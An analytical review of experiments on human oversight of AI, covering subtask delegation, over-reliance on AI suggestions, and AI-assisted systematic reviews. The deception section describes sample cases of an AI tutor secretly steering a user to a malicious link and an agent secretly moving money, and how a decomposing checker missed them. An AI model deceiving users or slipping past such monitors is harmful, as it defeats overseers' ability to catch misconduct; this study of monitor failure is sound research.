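Agarwal and colleagues found that participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Jain and colleagues' raters, by contrast, followed the AI's wrong judgements too readily. A bare prediction may be easier to dismiss than one that comes with several paragraphs of reasoning. Agarwal and colleagues also found that people made less effort when the AI was confident, which is another reason not to ask people to approve verdicts that are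 almost always right.

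## Giving people only the sub-questions the AI is unsure of

Routing gives a person the whole questions on which an AI has low confidence. In subtask delegation, the AI answers the sub-questions it is confident about and gives a person the rest. If only one of a claim's five parts is doubtful, this could save an overseer most of the work. Xu and colleagues tried subtask delegation in the same study as routing. Shi and colleagues, who include many of the same researchers, revised the method and tested it on about 20 times as many items. People using the revised version were slightly more accurate overall but caught far fewer of the AI's errors.

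### How the work is divided

In the first version, GPT-5-mini splits the question, answers each sub-question and gives each answer a confidence score from 0 to 1. Sub-questions with a score below 0.8 appear in orange, and the person has to answer them. The rest appear in green with the AI's answer filled in, which the person can correct or leave alone. GPT-5-mini then combines its own answers and the person's into a final answer.

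An AI checking the claim that the pool shortened its hours because fewer people were swimming might be 98% confident about the timetable, 95% confident that visits fell, and 50% confident about the council's reason. The overseer would then answer only the question about the reason. This works if the overseer rechecks the dates, but the sub-question that should prompt this, whether visits fell before the change, already has a green badge.

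On average, the AI produced about nine sub-questions and passed fewer than two of them to a person. Its average confidence was 0.55 on those and 0.94 on the ones it kept. If these scores are accurate, errors are independent, and the final answer depends on every sub-question, then seven answers at 0.94 are all correct only 65% of the time (0.94⁷). Even if a person answers both doubtful sub-questions perfectly, the final answer can't be right more often than that unless they also correct some of the AI's confident answers, which they have little reason to read under this design.

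### Gains on chained facts, and a score of zero on deception

Xu and colleagues tested delegation on 191 of their 1,886 questions, those on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. They used 69 of these to set routing thresholds and reported results for the other 122. Usually three people worked on each question in each condition, and the most common answer counted. A separate group saw the AI's two most likely answers instead of sub-questions. Converted from percentages, the numbers of correct answers were:

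| Type of question | Total | People alone | Two candidate answers | Delegation | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts on the web (FACTS Search) | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Long stories (QuALITY) | 16 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench) | 46 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
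| Deception by an AI (three datasets) | 17 | 9 | 13 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 47 | 36 | 46 |

Delegation scored higher than people working alone by 10 percentage points on FACTS Search, 25 on QuALITY and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam, or two, four and two questions. Overall, though, it did worse than people alone, the AI alone, and people with two candidate answers.

FACTS Search suits this method most naturally because many of its questions chain several facts together, such as finding a politician who joined a council in the year of some other event, and a person can look up each fact separately. People answered almost half of the sub-questions on this dataset, and the combination did better than either people or the AI alone.

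The gain on QuALITY is weak evidence about human oversight, because only 0.5% of the sub-questions went to people. The AI answered the rest and combined the answers, and the result matched the AI's own score. Xu and colleagues suggest that splitting the questions focused attention on the relevant passages.

On the deception questions, people read a conversation or a log of an AI agent's actions and had to say whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the question into ten sub-questions about gardening topics such as weeds, groundcover plants and ways to keep cats away. In another case, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the 14 sub-questions were about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. None were about whether the agent was doing anything suspicious,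 and the AI was confident enough to answer all 14 itself.

The paper's introduction describes the result on deception as a change of zero points, but it was a score of zero. That is strange for yes-or-no questions, since random guessing would get about half of them right. Even answering "no" every time should have got a few right, because about a third of the transcripts in the full datasets were honest. The combined answers probably often didn't address the question.

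This is the error of omission that Hu and colleagues found in automated checkers, and a confidence threshold can't catch it. The AI's confidence was about its answers on weeds and cats, which may well have been correct. A similar failure occurred in some of the reasoning puzzles. The AI translated each character's statement into formal logic with a confidence of 1.00, but no sub-question covered working out who was telling the truth.

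The fall on graduate-level science has other causes. On some questions the AI rated every part at 0.90 or higher, passed nothing to a person, and still got the final answer wrong. The baseline may also have been too high. The correct option always came first in this dataset, and people chose the first option 38% of the time, compared with 21% on other multiple-choice questions.

Without the deception questions, delegation got 36 of 105 right, people alone got 34 and the AI alone got 32. These differences are too small to rank the methods, but they suggest that repairing the lost purpose was the sensible next step.

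### Keeping the purpose in view

In the revised method, Gemini 3 Flash states the overall objective before it splits the item into sub-questions. It explains why each sub-question matters and notes whether its answer rests on the material provided or on background knowledge. It answers each sub-question several times, and the confidence score is now the share of runs that agree with the most common answer, instead of a confidence level that Gemini states. The person edits or accepts the confident answers, answers the ones left blank, and rates their own confidence. Gemini then either splits the unresolved parts further or proposes a final answer, which the person reviews.

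Shi and colleagues tested this on 3,957 items from eight datasets, chosen to resemble the work of overseeing AI. The tasks included judging whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, whether an AI's message was deceptive, and which statements about a culture were true. The 416 raters made 35,613 judgements, working alone, with delegation, or with three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three raters judged each item in each condition.

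The revision seems to have fixed the worst failure. On SHADE-Arena, a deception dataset used in both studies, groups using the revised method judged 72% of the 106 transcripts correctly, compared with about 60% for groups working alone. The first study's reported results included only six SHADE-Arena transcripts, all ones on which the AI was unsure, so the two studies' scores aren't directly comparable. Even so, splitting the task into sub-questions had evidently preserved the question of whether the AI was being deceptive.

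The earlier success on chained facts did not carry over to FACTS Search, where groups scored 80% alone and 77% with delegation on 240 test questions.

### Slightly more accurate, but catching fewer errors

Across all 3,957 items, group accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5% with delegation. The other rows of the table separate items by whether the AI, answering alone, had been right (q1) or wrong (q0):

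| | People alone | With the AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| **Delegation, with Gemini** | | |
| All items | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Gemini right | about 78% | about 89% |
| Gemini wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| **Three candidate answers, with Sonnet** | | |
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Sonnet right | about 76% | about 84% |
| Sonnet wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |

(The approximate figures follow from the reported changes and the overall accuracies.)

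Gemini alone was wrong on about 1,450 items. Groups working alone answered roughly 520 of these correctly, and groups with delegation answered roughly 320 correctly, which is 40% fewer. But groups with delegation correctly answered about 290 more of the items that Gemini had right. Overall, they scored about one percentage point higher than Gemini alone, while groups working alone did not outscore it.

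Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For the robot, approving a dangerous plan is presumably worse than refusing a safe one. People's accuracy on detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% alone to 84.9% with delegation and 81.2% with three candidate answers, while their accuracy on safe plans rose.

Delegation raised accuracy most on a small set of questions about bias and fairness, from 38% to 72% on the 58 test questions. Gemini alone also scored 72%, as it did on SHADE-Arena. Equal scores are what we would expect if people mostly approved what Gemini had written, though they don't prove that people gave the same answers as Gemini.

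### When the answers are already filled in

People probably missed the errors partly because they had little left to answer. On CulturalBench, the dataset of cultural facts and the largest of the eight, Gemini had already answered 96% of the sub-questions. In 86.5% of sessions, the person had no blanks to fill in. The method was designed to collect human answers, but it mostly showed people the AI's own case one sub-question at a time.

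One item shows how persuasive this can be. A user asks whether music can have harmful effects on hormones, and the rater must pick the better of two nearly identical replies. Only the first ends by asking whether the effects resemble those in a film the user watched. Gemini answered all its sub-questions with 100% confidence, concluding that the user's message didn't mention a film, that the first reply therefore contained an irrelevant or invented reference, and that the second reply was better overall. All three raters with delegation chose the second reply, while all three without it chose the first, as had the person in the original conversation.

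The rater's screen didn't show the earlier conversation, where the film may well have come up. Each step follows from what was on the screen, so Shi and colleagues rightly avoid calling the raters' choice a reasoning error. But the last "sub-question" was the whole question with the answer supplied, so a rater who accepted it was accepting an end-to-end verdict with two supporting statements above it.

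The answers an AI fills in can still influence how people answer the blanks it leaves. Another item asked for a Danish film director born 24 years after a certain singer and 60 years after a certain producer. Working alone, Gemini correctly named Nicolas Winding Refn. With delegation, each of the three raters started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and they reached three different wrong answers. One rater had seen the right name in the first round as an unresolved suggestion, but it was argued against and dropped in the second round.

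An experiment on labelling text gives more direct evidence about filling in answers for people. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to label the themes in excerpts from community conversations, many of them about COVID-19 vaccines. Some saw GPT-4's suggested labels as text, others found them already highlighted on the form, and a control group saw none. All five people who labelled an excerpt agreed with 8% of GPT-4's labels in the control group, compared with 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

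People with suggestions felt more confident but worked no faster. They were slower, possibly because they had one extra question to answer about each excerpt. When Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 using labels from people who had seen suggestions as the correct answers, its average F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although GPT-4 itself had not improved. A developer who scores a checker against verdicts that people approved with its help would get a similarly inflated score.

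Themes in a conversation are a matter of interpretation, so some of this agreement may be reasonable. Another experiment used a task with right and wrong answers. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that combined an assessment of the photographs with one of the specifications. Some people saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed.

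Agreement therefore didn't indicate whether the advice was right, but people who could see it followed the advice more, including when it was wrong. Something similar happens when pre-filled sub-questions all point to one verdict. When the two assessments disagreed, seeing them made no difference. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the parts only when they conflict, and explaining the conflict. That would at least prevent agreement from making people follow the advice more, but since seeing a conflict had no effect on their participants, any further benefit would have to come mostly from the explanation.

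### Reasons to be careful with the figures

Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and can't show that they assigned people at random, so they describe their comparisons as observational. Only 11 people made all the unassisted judgements of robot plans, about 175 each, while 43 people made the same number with delegation, about 45 each. Jain and colleagues had found that, among raters working without help, experienced ones did better than new ones. Some of the drop on unsafe plans could therefore be due to people in the delegation group having had less practice.

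On FACTS Search and CulturalBench, the Gemini used as the benchmark could search the web, but the Gemini that wrote the sub-questions could not. "Gemini wrong" therefore refers to the answer Gemini gave alone, which may differ from the advice the rater saw. A rater who followed bad advice on an item that Gemini with search got right would count as overturning a correct verdict. The 21.8% figure is the share of items Gemini alone got wrong that groups with delegation got right, so it is only a rough guide to how often people copied a wrong answer.

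Taking the most common of three answers can exaggerate a difference in accuracy. If three people make independent errors, their majority answer is right 35% of the time when each person is right 40% of the time, and 16% when each is right 25% of the time. A fall of 15 points for individuals therefore becomes 19 for the group. However, the individual results show the same pattern. Averaged over the eight datasets, individual accuracy with delegation fell by 10.8 points when Gemini was wrong (95% interval 8.0 to 13.7) and rose by 17.5 when Gemini was right.

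The researchers report that small choices in processing the data had large effects. Their software at first discarded a quarter of the unassisted answers on CulturalBench because people had typed them in an unexpected format, but it discarded almost none of the answers given with delegation. This difference accounted for most of delegation's apparent advantage on this dataset. The figures above use the corrected data, but this sensitivity to processing is a good reason not to make much of a two-point gain.

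### Candidate answers instead of sub-questions

Both studies also showed people the AI's most likely answers to the whole question, with a short argument for each. This keeps the question intact, so its purpose can't get lost as it did in the gardening conversation. In the first study, this helped individuals mainly when the AI was right. People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

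People in that study had tended to pick the first suggestion, so Shi and colleagues showed three candidates in random order and hid the AI's confidence in each. This did not solve the problem. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another was right, people who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time on deceptive messages and 16% on preferred replies. They couldn't see which candidate was Sonnet's top one, so presumably either the argument for that candidate was the most convincing or people were inclined to make the same mistake themselves.

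The first study had seemed to favour delegation on this point. When the AI was wrong, individual accuracy was 19.3% alone, 24.6% with two candidates and 20.5% with delegation, with no significant differences. When the AI was right, accuracy was 60.9% with two candidates but only 35.8% with delegation. Xu and colleagues took this as a sign that delegation carries less risk of over-reliance, because people answered sub-questions without seeing the AI's answers. But they also describe an interface that showed the AI's answer to every sub-question. The AI also wrote the final answer, so the low accuracy with delegation when it was right may reflect bad splitting of questions and bad recombination of answers more than independent human judgement.

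In the larger study, the two methods look equally bad for catching errors, but the results can't be used to rank them because each method was tested with a different model. Delegation always used Gemini, and the candidates always came from Sonnet. The budget didn't cover testing both methods with both models.

### Leaving the answers blank

Neither study tested the same sub-questions both with and without the AI's answers, so the missed errors could come from the answers or from how the sub-questions direct people's attention to some parts of an item and away from others.

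A randomised experiment with three groups could separate these explanations. One group would judge the whole item from the evidence, another would get sub-questions with the AI's answers filled in, and the third would get the same sub-questions and evidence with every answer blank. Suppose the first group caught 36% of the AI's errors and the second 22%, as in the larger study. A result of about 36% in the third group would suggest that the pre-filled answers caused the drop, while about 22% would point to the sub-questions themselves. Only a figure clearly above 36% would show that sub-questions help people find errors.

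In the experiment by He and colleagues, readers who judged the steps before seeing the AI's answers caught more of its errors than readers who were simply shown those answers, but no more than readers who had no steps. Leaving answers blank may therefore prevent the harm of showing the AI's answers without making people better at catching errors than they would be with no steps, although the experiment was too small to settle this.

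Independent answers also need a good rule for combining them. *Beyond AI advice* compares the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice before deciding, with one in which the person and the AI answer separately and a second person settles any disagreement. Across ten datasets, separate answers were 4.45 points more accurate overall but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. This is because both people have to be right to overturn a wrong AI answer, while only one has to be right to keep a correct one. If each person is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the result is right 36% of the time when the AI is wrong and 84% when it is right. An experiment with blank sub-questions could have the same problem if it kept the AI's answer unless two people rejected it.

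The blanks would have to include sub-questions the AI is confident about, since delegation already asks people about the others. Answering nine sub-questions takes much longer than answering two, so a practical version might blank out a random few of the confident ones for each person. Developers would then also learn how often the AI's confident answers are wrong. But some test items should have splits that leave out the question that matters, because a person could fill in ten blanks about weeds and cats correctly and still have no reason to look at the link.

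## AI systematic reviews checked stage by stage

Systematic reviewers already oversee AI by dividing every review into the same stages, from searching to grading the certainty of the evidence. Each stage leaves a record that a second person can check against the source. Methodologists wrote the questions long before any AI answered them, so an AI can't easily leave out the important one. GPT-5-mini made that mistake when it split a conversation containing a malicious link into questions about gardening.

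Most studies of these systems measure the AI alone, by comparing its output with human reviewers' answers. Only a few measure oversight, meaning how accurately reviewers check and correct that output. An AI that does well alone could still make mistakes that reviewers miss.

### How otto-SR did at each stage

otto-SR is a set of AI agents that carries out the most laborious parts of a systematic review. According to otto-SR's *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a web page about the system, Gemini 2.0 Flash converts the papers to text, GPT-4.1 screens abstracts and full papers, and o3-mini-high extracts the data. All three models are now old. Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, tested the AI alone at three stages, and compared it with graduate-level human researchers at the first two:

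| Stage | Material | otto-SR | Human researchers | Reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | 96.7% sensitivity, 97.9% specificity | 81.7% sensitivity, 98.1% specificity | The original reviewers' decisions after reading full papers |
| Data extraction | 4,495 data points from 495 studies | 93.1% accuracy | 79.7% accuracy | The original data, after blinded adjudication |
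| Risk of bias (RoB 2) | Part of a set of 345 studies from 12 reviews | Agreement of 0.98 (Gwet's AC2) | – | The original ratings, after blinded adjudication |

Sensitivity is the share of eligible studies that a screener keeps, and specificity is the share of ineligible ones that a screener rejects. Out of every 100 eligible studies, otto-SR missed about 3 and the human researchers missed about 18. Out of every 1,000 ineligible records, otto-SR kept 21 and the humans kept 19.

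Screening was graded against the original reviewers' decisions, so those reviewers would have scored 100% by definition. If they had overlooked an eligible study and otto-SR included it, that counted as an error for otto-SR. If both overlooked it, the grading would not detect the miss. Otto-SR outperformed graduate-level researchers, who may know less about a review's topic than the original reviewers.

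The reference for extraction is better, because adjudicators had gone over the original data first. At 93.1% accuracy, reviewers still have many errors to correct. The studies had about nine data points each, so if errors were independent, otto-SR would extract every data point correctly for about 53% of studies, and the human researchers for about 13%. Errors probably cluster in difficult papers, which would raise both shares.

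### Twelve updated Cochrane reviews

Cao and colleagues then used otto-SR to reproduce and update the main analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews, starting from 146,276 records. The system found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Some of the 50 extra studies may have been published after the original searches, so the original reviewers did not necessarily miss all of them.

otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of 0 studies per review. The quartiles, 0 and 0.25, suggest that nine of the 12 reviews lost nothing and three lost at least one study. One missing study can matter a great deal if it is a large trial.

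With the new data, two results became statistically significant and one stopped being significant. Counting changes by significance is crude. If the interval for a risk ratio moved from 0.84–1.01 to 0.83–0.99, the result would become significant, but a doctor would have little reason to do anything differently.

People did more of this work than the first version of the paper implied. When Cao and colleagues posted it in June 2025, they described a system that ran from the initial search to the analysis. In the abstract, which the otto-SR page reproduces, they concluded that language models can "autonomously conduct and update systematic reviews with superhuman performance". In the current abstract, they drop "autonomously" and "superhuman" and say that two people verified the screening and extraction behind the new meta-analyses. The first version's claim that the updates took two days instead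 of about 12 years of human work therefore probably covers only the system's part of the work.

The 12 updates show what otto-SR and its reviewers produced together, but they don't measure human oversight, because none of the study's four phases tests how many of otto-SR's errors people catch. Two people reviewed every discrepancy. If "discrepancy" means a difference from the original review, they had no reason to check anything that otto-SR and the original review both got wrong. Outside researchers couldn't easily test how many errors people catch, because the developers had not released the system as of 2026, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*.

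### Errors that a final conclusion hides

An AI's update of a review can reach the same conclusion as the original because two errors cancelled out. For example, the AI might have missed one trial that favoured the treatment and misread another that didn't. Someone can't find these errors from the conclusion alone, but can find both by checking the list of excluded studies and the table of extracted data.

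Some extraction errors also make a conclusion look stronger. A common one is copying the standard error into the standard deviation column. With 100 people in a group and a standard deviation of 10, the standard error is 1, so the trial appears ten times as precise as it is. If the variance between trials is zero, the trial's weight in the pooled result becomes 100 times too large. The pooled interval narrows, which someone reading only the conclusion would take as a sign of stronger evidence.

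AI systems seem to omit data more often than they get numbers wrong, and omissions are harder to notice. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* reports on a two-year programme that compared AI output with finished human reviews. Across 51,352 data points, the AI's median accuracy on what it extracted was 100%, but its median completeness was 92%. Completeness was lower for studies with many subgroups, dense data or non-significant findings.

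The last of these is the most worrying. If an AI omits non-significant results more often than significant ones, the pooled effect will be too large, even though every number a reviewer checks is correct. To catch this, a reviewer would have to search the paper for what the AI left out, which takes much longer than confirming what it filled in.

The same programme shows how a summary figure can mislead within a stage. When the AI screened full papers, its accuracy was 75–93%, but its specificity was only 6–22%, meaning it kept at least 78 of every 100 papers it should have rejected. Accuracy was this high because most of the papers belonged in the reviews. The developers had set the AI to keep anything doubtful. This is reasonable if people then read what it keeps, but it saves them little work.

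Results also vary with the material. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, the AI extracted data with an average accuracy of 73% and got about a quarter of the cost data wrong. It made at least one mistake in every study.

### Five tests of risk-of-bias ratings

Assessing risk of bias needs more judgement than the other two stages. Five recent studies tested how well language models, without human help, apply RoB 2, Cochrane's five-domain tool for randomised trials. Their results range from barely better than chance to better than most pairs of experts.

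*Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 100 trials from meta-analyses in leading medical journals. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and two older models on 97 trials from one Cochrane review of mental health programmes. *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* (Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier model on 100 trials. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) and *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu, 2026) reported smaller tests.

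| Study | Model | Trials | Overall rating | Best domain | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisele-Metzger and colleagues | Claude 2 | 100 | κ = 0.22 | Missing data, κ = 0.31 | Reported result, κ = 0.10 |
| Huang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40 | 65–70% accuracy | Reported result, 94% | Departures from the intervention, 55% |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | o3, DeepSeek v3, Gemini Flash 2.0, Grok 3 | 100 | κ = 0.06 to 0.13 | – | – |
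| Lai, Lin and Liu | o3-mini-high | 29 | 79–86% accuracy | Measurement, 88% | Randomisation, 62% |
| Liang and colleagues | GPT-5 | 97 | κ = 0.78 | Randomisation, κ = 0.70 | Measurement, κ = 0.31 |

(Lai, Lin and Liu counted "some concerns" and "high risk" as one category, which makes agreement easier. Huang and colleagues' figures are for agreement with their own panel of reviewers.)

A better model can't be the main reason for the gap between studies. GPT-5 reached a κ of 0.78 on Liang and colleagues' 97 trials, but the far older GPT-3.5 reached 0.42 on the same trials, several times higher than any of Nyrhi and colleagues' models did on theirs. Liang and colleagues' trials all came from one Cochrane review, whose authors presumably applied one set of standards to similar studies, while Nyrhi and colleagues' trials came from six meta-analyses, each with its own authors. The Cochrane review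 also came out in 2023, two years before GPT-5, so its ratings may have been in the model's training data.

Results for individual domains are no more consistent. Measurement of the outcome was the best-scoring domain in Lai, Lin and Liu and the worst in Liang and colleagues. Much of this difference comes from the studies using different statistics. Cochrane reviewers had rated 25 of the 29 trials in Lai, Lin and Liu as low risk in that domain, so an assessor who rated every trial "low" would have scored 86%, almost the same as the AI. Across all five domains, that assessor would have scored 79%, compared with 73% for the AI on its first attempt and 76% on its second. But the assessor would have missed all 31 problems that the Cochrane reviewers had found, while the AI noticed 19 on its first attempt and 17 on its second.

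### Agreement statistics that hide missed problems

As the experts' labels for Reddit claims showed, κ can be very low when one rating is much more common than the others. Suppose two assessors judge 100 trials. They both rate 90 as low risk, and each rates a different five of the remaining ten as high risk and the rest as low. They agree on 90% of the trials. But two assessors who each rate 95% of trials as low risk would agree on 90.5% by chance, so κ is −0.05. Gwet's coefficient, in its simplest form, estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.89.

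otto-SR's 0.98 is a Gwet coefficient, so it can't be set beside the κ values in the table. Nyrhi and colleagues report both statistics. Their four models' Gwet coefficients on RoB 2 ranged from 0.17 to 0.45, higher than their κ values but still far below otto-SR's. Adjudication may explain some of the remaining difference, since it should remove careless ratings from the reference answers.

An overseer can't tell from either statistic how many flawed trials the AI fails to flag. In Nyrhi and colleagues' study, Gemini Flash 2.0 agreed most with the human ratings by both measures, but it identified only 5% of the trials that people had rated as high risk. o3 had the lowest agreement but identified 55% of them. A review team that chose its model by κ would have picked the one that identified the fewest high-risk trials.

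The other three models were mostly too strict and rated many low-risk trials as having some concerns. One reason was that the models failed to fetch public trial protocols, even after finding the registration numbers, and then marked trials down because no protocol was available. When Nyrhi and colleagues substituted the human ratings in that domain, overall agreement hardly improved, so the models must have been too strict in other domains too.

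On Cochrane's older tool, the AI erred by being too lenient instead. Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, gave ChatGPT only the methods sections of 75 trials. People had rated 53 of these trials as high risk, and ChatGPT rated 12 of the 53 as low risk. An overseer therefore can't rely on a rule such as "the AI is usually too harsh".

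There is also a general reason to distrust good scores. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for systematic reviews*, examined 229 evaluations covering 440 tasks. A basic precaution is to set the test material aside before adjusting the instructions to the AI, so that nobody tunes the instructions to the test. The researchers found no report of this precaution in 99.8% of the tasks, which is all but one. (Some teams do keep separate trials for developing their instructions. Rose and colleagues used 25, Huang and colleagues six and Lai, Lin and Liu three.)

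### How well experts agree with each other

An AI that disagrees with an expert is wrong only if the expert is right, and experts often disagree on RoB 2 ratings. Nyrhi and colleagues put typical agreement between trained reviewers at a κ of 0.15 to 0.20. In a study by Minozzi and colleagues, experienced reviewers reached a κ of 0.16 on the overall rating and between 0.04 and 0.45 on the domains. Huang and colleagues cite this study for the tool's low reliability.

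By that standard, the weakest models in the table are not far behind people, and GPT-5 is well ahead. But the comparison isn't quite fair to either side, because the human figures come from individuals working separately, while the AI figures measure agreement with a consensus or a published rating, which should contain fewer errors. A κ of 0.78 shows that GPT-5 could reproduce one team's ratings, but another team might have rated the same trials differently.

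Training can raise agreement a good deal. Huang and colleagues' three reviewers spent a week preparing together before they rated 46 trials independently:

| | Agreement among the three reviewers (κ) | Their consensus matched Cochrane's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 0.67 | 80% |
| Departures from the intervention (effect of assignment) | 0.27 | 85% |
| Departures from the intervention (effect of adhering) | 0.54 | 95% |
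| Missing data | 0.87 | 85% |
| Measurement of the outcome | 0.61 | 67.5% |
| Selection of the reported result | 0.58 | 77.5% |
| Overall (effect of assignment) | 0.57 | 85% |

Even these reviewers agreed with Cochrane's authors on the risk of bias in measurement for only about two thirds of the trials. Most of the disagreement was about a single rule, for trials where patients know which treatment they had and report their own symptoms, but the staff who record the symptoms don't know. Huang and colleagues' reviewers thought the measurement was at risk in this situation, while some Cochrane authors thought it wasn't, because the staff were blinded.

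They also disagreed about randomisation, for a different reason. One Cochrane team had accepted a trial whose report never mentioned concealing the allocation, reasoning that an experienced investigator ran it and had probably left out the details to save words. An AI that reads only the paper can't know this, and even if it could, it isn't clear that it should give the trial credit.

The reference answers also contain plain mistakes. Lai, Lin and Liu found what they took to be a typing error in Cochrane's ratings of one trial. In one domain, the AI's second attempt happened to match the error, so correcting the error lowered the AI's score.

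### Correct ratings without support in the trial report

Liang and colleagues checked whether the AI's answers had any basis in the trial reports, which an overseer would want to know and can't learn from agreement statistics. For each answer, software retrieved the five passages that best matched its wording, and a second AI judged whether the passages supported the answer, contradicted it, or did neither.

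When the ratings were reduced to two categories, GPT-5 agreed with the human reviewers on the overall rating of every trial. But the checker found support for only about 64% of its answers. A reviewer who compared only the overall ratings would have missed the answers for which the checker found no support.

The 64% is probably too low. Support rose when the checker saw more passages, so some answers may have had support that the search missed. The checker was also GPT-5, which may share the blind spots of the model it was checking. (A smaller step towards the same goal is to build the link to the source into the assistant, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment*, set out to do.)

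Because RoB 2's overall rating generally follows the worst domain, overall ratings can also agree by accident. If the reviewers rate a trial as high risk because many people dropped out, and the AI rates it as high risk because patients assessed their own symptoms, their overall ratings still match. This may partly explain why GPT-5 agreed with people more on the overall rating than on any single domain.

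In 55 of the 74 disagreements that Lai, Lin and Liu examined, the AI had the same facts as Cochrane's authors but drew a different conclusion. In the other 19, it had taken different facts from the paper. Huang and colleagues give an example in which Claude correctly quoted a sentence saying that a psychologist had produced the random list with a function in Microsoft Excel, then answered that there was no information on how the list was made. An overseer who saw the quotation would spot this error at once, but would need to know the tool's rules to catch the error in many of the 55 disagreements.

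### Letting the tool combine the AI's answers

RoB 2's algorithm for turning signalling answers into ratings makes it possible to separate the AI's sub-answers from its recombination of them. Claude gave the same answer as Huang and colleagues' reviewers on 83% of signalling questions, but its ratings did not always follow from its own answers. The researchers therefore ignored those ratings and applied the algorithm to its answers:

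| Agreement with the reviewers | Claude's own rating | Algorithm applied to Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 85% | 85% |
| Departures (effect of assignment) | 65% | 67.5% |
| Departures (effect of adhering) | 55% | 95% |
| Missing data | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Measurement of the outcome | 76.3% | 85% |
| Overall (effect of adhering) | 70% | 90% |

The algorithm never did worse in these rows. Its largest gains were on 20 trials for which the reviewers had rated every overall risk as high, mostly because the papers reported little about adherence. Answering "high" every time would have matched those overall ratings perfectly, so the gains are less impressive than they look. Still, the result suggests an easy check, in which software applies the algorithm to the AI's answers and alerts a reviewer wherever the algorithm's rating differs from the AI's own.

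A fixed rule can't correct a wrong sub-answer, though, and one wrong answer leads to others. When Claude misread how many people had joined or finished a trial, it miscalculated the share of missing data and then got later questions in that domain wrong. An overseer who corrected only the last answer would leave the original misreading in place.

### Experiments in which reviewers worked with the AI

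The first randomised trial of oversight at this stage came before large language models. Arno and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy and Efficiency of Machine Learning-Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessments*, gave some reviewers suggestions from RobotReviewer, a machine-learning system, while others worked without them. The trial tested whether the suggestions made reviewers less accurate, and found that assisted assessments were no less accurate, within a margin fixed in advance. It did not establish that the suggestions saved time. RobotReviewer was much simpler than current models, so the trial is better evidence of how careful reviewers treat suggestions than of how much a current model would help them.

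For data extraction there is newer and larger evidence. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared extraction by a version of Claude, verified by a reviewer, with extraction done entirely by people in six systematic reviews then in progress. Adjudicators who didn't know which method had produced an answer decided what was correct.

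| 9,341 data items from 63 studies | AI, then a human check | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Share of the available data found (sensitivity) | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Share of recorded data that was correct | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Checking the AI took a median of 41 minutes less per study than working without it. This is the best evidence that experts can oversee an AI in this way without losing accuracy. The blinding matters because Schroeder and colleagues had shown that an AI's score rises if the people who set the reference answers have seen its suggestions.

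The 91.0% figure doesn't measure how well the reviewers caught Claude's errors. If Claude alone was right on 85% of the items and the reviewers never changed a correct answer to a wrong one, they caught 40% of its errors, but if Claude alone was right on 91%, they may have caught none. Missed items were the most common error with both methods, and a person verifying entries has nothing to check when a cell is empty.

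The two methods disagreed on 22.8% of items, but their error rates add up to only 20%, so the adjudicators must have accepted both answers on at least 2.8% of items. People who compare two extractions will therefore spend some of their time on differences that don't matter.

Two other studies tested AI assistance with only two people each. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two medical researchers extracted data with 85% accuracy when they had an AI's suggestions and 80% without them, and the suggestions cut their time by 27%. In *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models*, two people screened records that an AI had ranked by likely relevance. Their recall was 71% higher in relative terms than without the AI, and they took 44% less time. Results from two people can show that a system is usable, but they are weak evidence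 about reviewers in general.

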